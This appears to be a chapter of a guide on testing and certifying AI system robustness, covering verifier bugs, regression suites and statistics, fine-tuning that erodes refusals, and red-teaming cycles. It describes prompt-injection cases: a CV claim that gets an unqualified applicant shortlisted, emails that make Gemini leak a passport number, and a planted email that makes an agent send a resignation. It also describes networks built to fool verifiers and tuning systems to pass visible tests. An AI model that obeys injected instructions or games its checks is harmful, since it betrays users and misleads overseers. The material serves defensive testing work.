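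The strongest CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 75.3% at 8/255, more than twice the best certified figure here. That figure was measured with attacks, so it is an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy, while certified accuracy is a lower bound, and the two figures come from different networks. A provider that requires proof currently has to accept a much less accurate model.

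### Errors in the verifiers

A proof is only as reliable as the program that produces it. In the 2023 competition, a verifier called Marabou reported that it had proved every case in a set of transformer problems. The result later turned out to be wrong because of a problem with an external program that Marabou used. The competition's usual cross-check could not reveal the error because no other verifier had found a counterexample.

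Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench*, a test for errors in verifiers. They trained 26 small networks to give wrong answers at certain secret points but correct ones nearby. They discarded any point found by strong attacks, including AutoAttack and a gradient search with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each. This left 206 hidden counterexamples. Any verifier that reports one of these cases as proven must contain an error.

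Three well-known verifiers have produced false proofs. The 2023 version of Marabou falsely "proved" 29 of 30 cases on two transformers and one other network. On one network with average pooling, which summarises small areas of an image, α,β-CROWN and another verifier, NeuralSAT, both falsely "proved" all nine cases in one of their modes. Both used the same software library, which wrongly treated these areas as never overlapping. The library's developers corrected the error after receiving the test cases. A provider that checks one verifier's result with another should therefore make sure that the two don't share proving code.

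The competition has since adopted this kind of test. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) included problems that all have a counterexample, so any claim to have proved one of them indicates a bug. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues still counted incorrect results from eight of the 13 verifiers, ranging from one for α,β-CROWN to 955 for a new program with a late bug. These included both false proofs and invalid counterexamples. Vibecheck had no incorrect results, but a false proof is counted only if somebody produces a valid counterexample. The organisers eventually want to require verifiers to produce proofs that can be checked separately.

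Even a correct proof may not apply to the product, because computers round numbers. In common 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while subtracting first gives 1. A network can therefore produce slightly different results on different hardware. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order or precision of such calculations and change their behaviour in response. Such networks could mislead all the verifiers they tested. A malicious supplier could use the same method to sell a network that passes verification but misbehaves in a hospital.

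ISO's draft recommends statistical tests for ordinary rounding differences whenever deployment changes a network's arithmetic or software. The X-ray provider should run them on the hardware that hospitals use. These tests would probably miss a deliberately hidden change in behaviour, so the provider still needs evidence about the supplier.

### Limits that attackers ignore

Critics of certificates object that real attackers don't stay within the certified limits. An attacker trying to fool an X-ray model, for example, has no reason to keep the total change below 1.16. Talluri notes that real adversaries combine geometric changes, changes in meaning and compression, while much research relies on a single mathematical measure of distance.

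Defenders of mathematical guarantees reply that all other evidence depends on the tester's skill. The 206 hidden counterexamples support them, since a tester relying on AutoAttack would have passed every one of those cases. But Zhou and colleagues created these weak points deliberately, so the examples don't show how often ordinary networks have similar ones. Guarantees also depend on the skill of the people who choose the limit and write the verifier.

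The objection is strongest for images because nothing outside the model enforces the limit. A secure connection between scanner and software could stop small changes, but it would also stop large ones, so the certificate would add little. Limits make more sense when a system has a few inputs with a physical meaning. One long-standing competition problem uses an aircraft collision avoidance network with 13,000 parameters and only five inputs. Three verifiers solved all 186 cases, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for 47. The provider of a credit-scoring system with a small network could similarly try to prove that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score.

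For training data, the provider can enforce the limit itself. If each hospital employee can add at most ten unreviewed X-rays, 20 colluding employees can insert at most 200. A vote of 700 to 300 withstands 200 insertions, whatever the images contain, provided the leading answer wins ties.

The loss of accuracy from using 1,000 small models is still a serious obstacle. The X-ray provider could reduce it by starting every model from the same pre-trained network and training only the final layer separately. The certificate would then cover the provider's own X-rays but not the downloaded network. A backdoor in that network could change all 1,000 votes to the same wrong diagnosis, which would then receive the largest possible certificate.

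## Regression suites: keeping repaired failures repaired

Every test and certificate described so far applies to one version of a system. The provider will eventually replace that version, and a new version can bring back a failure the provider has already repaired. A regression suite is a fixed set of tests that the provider reruns on every new version to check that what worked before still works, including past repairs.

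### One failure, from discovery to release gate

Suppose an outside tester finds a weakness in version 4.1 of the hiring system. A hospital is recruiting nurses, and an applicant without a nursing licence hides a sentence in the CV saying the job no longer requires one. The system shortlists this applicant.

The provider first has to reproduce the failure, which requires the CV, the job description, the other applications in the pool, and the exact versions of the model, prompt, filters and text-extraction software. The applicant reaches the shortlist in 62 of 200 runs with this material, and in none of 200 runs with the same material without the hidden sentence.

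The provider then removes one element at a time to see what the failure depends on. Neither the white text nor the praise in the same paragraph matters. One visible sentence is enough to cause the failure, because the model treats what a CV says about the job as true. A filter for hidden text would have stopped this CV but not the same sentence in plain view. The provider should still keep the original CV as a test, because the hidden text might matter again if the text extraction changes.

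The provider then varies the false claim by rewording it, translating it, moving it around the CV, and applying it to degrees, work permits and years of experience. It also writes honest CVs as controls, such as one from a nurse who qualified under older licensing rules and explains them. Without these controls, a repair that rejects every CV containing the word "licence" would pass the tests.

The expected result can't be an exact text, because the model words its answers differently each time. It can be an outcome that ordinary software can check, such as whether the unlicensed applicant is on the shortlist. The provider runs the new tests on version 4.1 before repairing anything, since a test that the faulty version passes can't show that the repair worked. It then trains the model to take job requirements only from the employer, releases this as version 4.2, and adds the tests to the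 suite with a record like this one:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Origin | Outside tester, version 4.1 |
| Failure | A false statement about job requirements gets an unqualified applicant shortlisted |
| Threat model | An applicant who can edit only their own CV, doesn't know the system's instructions, and can apply many times |
| System version | Fails on 4.1, passes on 4.2, with the versions of the model, prompt, filters and text extraction |
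| Tests | Original CV, reduced CV, 40 variants (20 of them hidden from the developers), 40 honest controls |
| Number of runs | 300 for each test |
| Pass rule | The unqualified applicant is shortlisted in at most 2 of 300 runs, and honest applicants do no worse than in version 4.2 |
| Rerun after | Any change to the model, training data, prompt, filters or text extraction |
| Owner | Head of security testing, who alone can approve an exception, in writing |

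The list of changes has to be broad because a new prompt template or an updated document collection can alter a product's behaviour without any visible change to its code, as Zhou (2026) points out in *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software*. The provider also can't save time by rerunning only the tests it expects to fail. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for a measurement that predicts negative flips, the cases a new version gets wrong after the previous version got them right, and found none that worked across tasks.

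If a test fails, the release stops. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) calls this a compatibility gate and sets a separate threshold for each type of risk, so that a better average can't hide a security failure. In its example of a code-writing assistant, database code must pass more than 95% of its tests, and no security violations are allowed.

A gate only works if the provider knows something has changed, and the supplier of a hosted language model can alter it without changing its name. Chishti and colleagues cite a study in which the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. In their own trial, a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one for safe encoding the next. They suspect an unannounced change, but they ran each prompt only three to five times, so chance could also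 explain the result. A function that fails 20% of the time passes three runs in a row about half the time.

The hiring provider should therefore also run part of the suite on a schedule, even when its own developers have changed nothing. It should ask the supplier for fixed model versions too, because it can't block an update if the old version no longer exists.

### How a new defence undoes an old one

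A later repair can undo an earlier one. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, trained CIFAR-10 classifiers against four attacks that became known one after another. The attacks made changes of limited overall size, warped the image slightly, changed each pixel value by at most 8/255, and shifted the colours. The developers repaired the weakness to warping in round 2, and the table tracks robust accuracy on warped images.

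| Round and newest attack | Newest attack only | Newest attack, with penalty | All known attacks | All known attacks, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Overall size | 2.1% | 48.2% | 2.1% | 48.2% |
| 2. Warping | 54.5% | 61.5% | 54.3% | 65.1% |
| 3. Pixel values | 11.2% | 47.3% | 48.1% | 61.6% |
| 4. Colours | 3.9% | 25.8% | 44.8% | 58.5% |

When the model was trained on only the newest attack, two more rounds undid almost all of the repair. Clean accuracy rose from 80.9% to 90.4% over those rounds, so an ordinary accuracy test would have shown steady improvement. The round 2 repair had also cut accuracy under the original size-limited attack from 69.7% to 45.5%. That accuracy recovered in round 3, probably because the two kinds of limit are similar.

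"All known attacks" means that each batch of training images used one attack from the list, chosen more often if the model was still weak against it. The penalty discourages the model from changing its output scores much when someone alters an image:

penalty = λ × average over images of max ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖

h(x) is the list of scores for the original image, x′ is an altered version within the attack's limit, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Dai and colleagues proved that the gap between a model's losses under two attacks is at most a constant times the average of the largest shifts that the two attacks can cause in the scores, added together, plus a term for sampling error. If neither attack can shift the scores far, a model that resists one of them should do nearly as well against the other.

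After round 4, the model trained only on the newest attack withstood all four attacks on 2.5% of images. Training on all known attacks with the penalty raised this to 34.9%. Training a model from scratch against whichever attack was hardest for each image reached 37.4% but took 61 hours instead of 27. Training from scratch also did better than updating on the two other image collections in the study. A provider that has repaired its model several times should therefore compare it with a freshly trained one from time to time.

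Talluri notes that the attacks in these experiments came from a closed list, so the results offer no assurance about other types.

### How ordinary fine-tuning weakens safety training

A change unrelated to security can also undo a repair. According to *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), Qi and co-authors showed in 2023 that fine-tuning a language model on harmless data can weaken its refusals of harmful requests. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that the damage sometimes peaks after only 100 examples.

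In the largest of the recent experiments, *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models on five ordinary datasets in 138 runs, then gave each fine-tuned model 288 harmful requests. In 84 of the 138 runs, the share of harmful requests that the model carried out rose by at least 10 percentage points.

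The type of training data made a large difference. Llama-3.1-8B originally carried out 0.7% of the requests. It carried out 34% to 59% after training on 1,600 general instructions and answers, but no more than 1.4% after training on maths problems or medical exam questions. Eiras and co-authors had reported in 2025 that this distinction matters for safety, but it isn't dependable. Training on the same maths problems made OLMo-2-13B comply with harmful requests more often, by 23 to 35 points. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety in Llama-3.1-8B after training on those problems, which contradicts Cao and colleagues' result for that model. Differences in training settings or safety tests may explain the discrepancy.

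Runs with the same model and data but different random seeds also differed by up to 26 points. If the hiring provider tests one training run and then repeats the training to produce the version it sells, it hasn't tested that version.

Cao and colleagues also examined the models' internal activations with linear probes fitted to the original models to separate harmful from harmless requests. At the end of the user's request, the probes worked as well as before in all 138 cases. At the last position before the answer, however, the gap between harmful and harmless requests had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in models with weakened refusals and 87% in the others. The weakened models still represented whether a request was harmful, but this information affected their answers less.

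That second reading could serve as a quick first check, because it needs no generated answers. It ranked fine-tuned versions of the same model fairly reliably by how much their refusals had weakened. The provider would still need the full suite, since the reading doesn't translate into a failure rate and its level differs between models. These experiments measured refusals, so a model's resistance to false claims in a CV could hold up better or worse.

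### A failure in 2% of runs

Suppose the hiring provider fine-tunes version 4.2 to write better summaries, and in version 4.3 the licence trick works again in 2% of runs. A single test run would miss this 98% of the time. The chance that n independent runs all pass is 0.98ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 149. So the provider needs about 150 runs to catch the failure with 95% probability. The rule of three gives the same estimate, since 3/0.02 = 150.

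Common practice falls well short of that. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests 10 to 50 runs per task and says that safety-critical tests must pass every time. Even with 50 runs, a failure that occurs in 2% of runs would go unnoticed 36% of the time. Chishti and colleagues list the number of runs needed as an open question. It depends on how rare a failure the provider wants to catch, and a failure that occurs in 0.1% of runs requires about 3,000 runs.

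The provider could spread 150 runs over 15 variants, ten for each. If every variant works 2% of the time, the chance of catching the problem is still 95%. If only one variant works, the chance is 97% when it works in 30% of runs, but only 18% when it works in 2%. Spreading the runs is sensible for a quick check during development, but doing all 150 runs on each variant is better before a release.

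Sometimes the old version isn't perfect either, and the provider wants to know whether the new one is worse. *AgentAssay* (2026) calls a change a regression only if it is statistically significant and also larger than a minimum that matters in practice, δ. The number of runs needed on each version is:

n ≥ (z₁₋α + z₁₋β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / δ²

p₁ and p₂ are the old and new pass rates, and the z values come from the normal distribution. Suppose the old version resists an attack in 98% of runs and the provider wants to detect a fall to 93%. With a 5% false alarm rate (α) and an 80% chance of detection (1 − β), it needs 210 runs on each version. Smaller changes quickly become expensive, because halving δ roughly quadruples the number of runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) gives an example for AI agents, where detecting a change of two percentage points takes about 9 repeats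 of the evaluation and a change of one point takes 36.

### When two thousand tests run at once

More runs also produce more false alarms. Suppose the suite has 2,000 tests, and a healthy system fails each one in 0.05% of runs for no important reason. The table compares several pass rules.

| Pass rule for each test | Chance of catching a 2% failure | False alarms among 2,000 healthy tests |
|---|---|---|
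| No failure in 1 run | 2% | 1 |
| No failure in 10 runs | 18% | 10 |
| No failure in 150 runs | 95% | 145 |
| At most 1 failure in 300 runs | 98% | 20 |
| At most 2 failures in 300 runs | 94% | 1 |

A rule of no failures in 150 runs would block practically every release. Staff would soon start overriding the alarms, including the one for the real failure. Allowing two failures in 300 runs catches the 2% failure almost as often and raises about one false alarm per release.

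Another common response to an alarm is to rerun the test and accept the second result. With 50 new runs, a real failure that occurs 2% of the time would pass the second test in more than a third of cases. The provider should instead add the new runs to the old ones and apply the rule to the total. It could run each test 150 times, pass it if nothing fails, and otherwise continue to 300 runs and pass it if at most two of the 300 fail. For a healthy system, this reduces the total from 600,000 runs to about 320,000, but it also lowers the chance of catching the 2% failure from 94% to 91%.

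When a single failure could kill someone, a pass rule that allows any failures is hard to defend. Requiring zero failures doesn't solve the problem, because zero failures in 300 runs still leaves an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate. The provider would do better to change the design so that the model can't cause the harm by itself.

Automatic grading can also cause false alarms. Cao and colleagues used two language models to judge the answers, and for most of the fine-tuned versions, their verdicts on whether the model had complied differed in 1.3% of cases. If a judge wrongly reports a failure in 1% of runs, 78% of tests with no real failures will show at least one in 150 runs. This is another reason to test for outcomes that ordinary software can check, such as a name on a shortlist.

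Pass rules also miss changes that nobody wrote a test for. *RADE* (2026) suggests measuring the share of requests for which two consecutive versions choose a different type of outcome, such as answering, declining or passing the case to a person:

D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

If version 4.3 sends 4% of applications to a different destination than version 4.2 did, someone should read those applications, although some of the changes may be improvements. D stays at zero if the system's answers change but the types of outcome don't, so the provider still has to check whether the answers are right.

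### Known triggers and removed data

Poisoning needs its own tests, because a backdoor can return if a provider reuses the data or the model that first carried it. Suppose the X-ray provider discovers that someone added 80 images to its training data, each with a small white square in the corner and labelled "no pneumonia". The provider deletes the images and retrains the network.

The provider can test every later version by adding the square to several hundred pneumonia images that the model hasn't trained on, and counting how many diagnoses change to "no pneumonia" when the square is added. It should also try other corners, sizes and shades of grey. An image classifier normally gives the same answer for the same image on the same hardware, so the provider needs many images but only one run of each.

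The 80 images can still be used to test the data checks. The provider can store them separately and compare their hashes with those of all new training data, in case a backup or another hospital's archive contains copies. Before each retraining, it should also run altered copies, which hashes won't catch, through its screening and count how many are missed.

The provider should repeat its scans for unknown backdoors on each new version and each newly downloaded base network. A harmless shortcut that set off a false alarm last time will probably do so again, so a new alarm is more informative than a repeated one. The planted-poison test needs repeating only when the training method or the data checks change.

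Emergency rollbacks are easy to forget in regression testing. If version 7 fails and the hospital goes back to version 5, every failure repaired after version 5 comes back. The provider should run the current suite on the version it keeps as a fallback, and replace that version if it fails.

These tests also fit the draft cybersecurity standard. CEN-CENELEC defines "control", the last of the Act's five verbs, to include measures that reduce the recurrence of attacks. A dated series of reports showing that the same trigger fails to work on every version would be direct evidence of reduced recurrence, at least for triggers already found.

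### How a suite goes stale

A regression suite can keep passing while the system gets weaker, partly because developers see which tests fail and adjust the system until those tests pass. Suppose version 4.6 of the hiring system resists 196 of the 200 attack texts that the developers can see but only 168 of 200 similar texts that they can't. A gap that large would almost never occur by chance, so the developers have probably tuned the system to the visible wording.

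Tests can also leak into training data. For example, a developer might paste a failing CV into a bug report, and the model could learn the answer when the provider later trains on its bug reports. If the provider publishes its tests, the supplier of the language model might also collect them from the web. The provider can put a unique code in each test document and search its own training data for the codes before training, but it can't search the supplier's data.

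Attackers also move on to other methods, and a suite that every model passes no longer distinguishes good versions from bad ones. For this reason, OpenAI replaced some of its standard safety tests with harder ones built from cases that its existing models did not yet handle well. A long record of failed attacks can be just as uninformative. Willison (2026) argues that someone with a more sophisticated approach could still succeed after 6,000 failed prompt injection attempts.

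Keeping some test variants hidden helps prevent developers from tuning the system to them and reduces the risk of leaks. A separate team should write these variants and tell the developers only whether each group of them passed. When a hidden test fails, the developers need to see it to fix the problem, so it moves to the visible set and the separate team writes a new one. Developers learn a little from each result even without seeing the tests, so the separate team should regularly replace part of the hidden set.

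Old tests should stay in the suite. In Dai and colleagues' experiment, the repair against warping was nearly gone two rounds later, and a provider that had retired its warping tests would not have noticed. If the suite becomes too slow, the provider can merge tests that always fail together, or run a small selection after each change and the full suite before a release.

The provider needs to run a fresh search against each new version to find new kinds of attack, which hidden variants and rotation will not reveal. For image classifiers, the provider should store the attack program as well as the altered images, because an image designed to fool version 4 may fail on version 5 even if a new search would find a successful one within seconds. Fixed sets of attack texts have the same weakness.

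### Google DeepMind's cycle of attack, repair and retest

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind put its Gemini models through this cycle. In the tests, a user asks Gemini to summarise an email or calendar entry that contains an instruction to send the attacker private information from earlier in the conversation, such as a passport number.

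Several automated attackers wrote and refined these instructions. One used a language model to propose wordings and a second model to criticise them. Another, called TAP, explored a branching tree of wordings and dropped the weak ones. A third attacker added random words and kept those that raised the chance of success. Each attacker developed its instructions using one set of invented conversations, and the researchers tested its best instruction on conversations outside that set. Finding a highly successful instruction against Gemini 2.0 cost less than $10.

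To repair the model, the researchers collected successful attacks, used another program to generate thousands more like them, and paired each with a response that ignored the attack and did what the user had asked. They fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 on these pairs. They included attacks through email but left out attacks through the calendar, so that they could test whether the training also helped the model resist those.

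They then reran 1,799 stored attack prompts written for Gemini 2.0. The success rate was 92% on the old model and 18% on the new one. A provider with only a regression suite would have stopped there, but the researchers also let the attackers start again on the new model:

| Attacker | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
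| Proposer and critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Random words | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The repair stopped nearly all of the attacks that used random words, but TAP still succeeded in 94.6% of the calendar tests. The 18% figure is an average over many stored prompts, while the 94.6% figure is the result for the single best new instruction. A real attacker would use the best instruction, so the 94.6% figure is more relevant. Shi and colleagues write that they would have overestimated the model's robustness without the new attacks.

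Combining two defences worked better. A warning placed after the untrusted text had limited TAP's success rate to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 in the calendar test, and using the warning with the newly trained model lowered the rate to 6.2%. However, the warning told the model not to reveal private information, and some users will want it to share their details with people they trust.

These models date from early 2025, and the cycle has since become faster and more automated. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the browser agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI used the attack to strengthen its defences and released a retrained model to all users of the browser.

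OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) follows one kind of attack across several model versions. An early version of GPT-Red, an AI model trained to attack other models, learned to pass off its own text as the target's reasoning. This worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also checked that the newer model hadn't become safer just by refusing legitimate requests. The honest controls in the hiring suite serve the same purpose.

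GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, but this rate is partly the result of OpenAI having used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that instructions hidden in outside content, the kind of attack a hiring system faces, succeeded 3.77% of the time on the same model.
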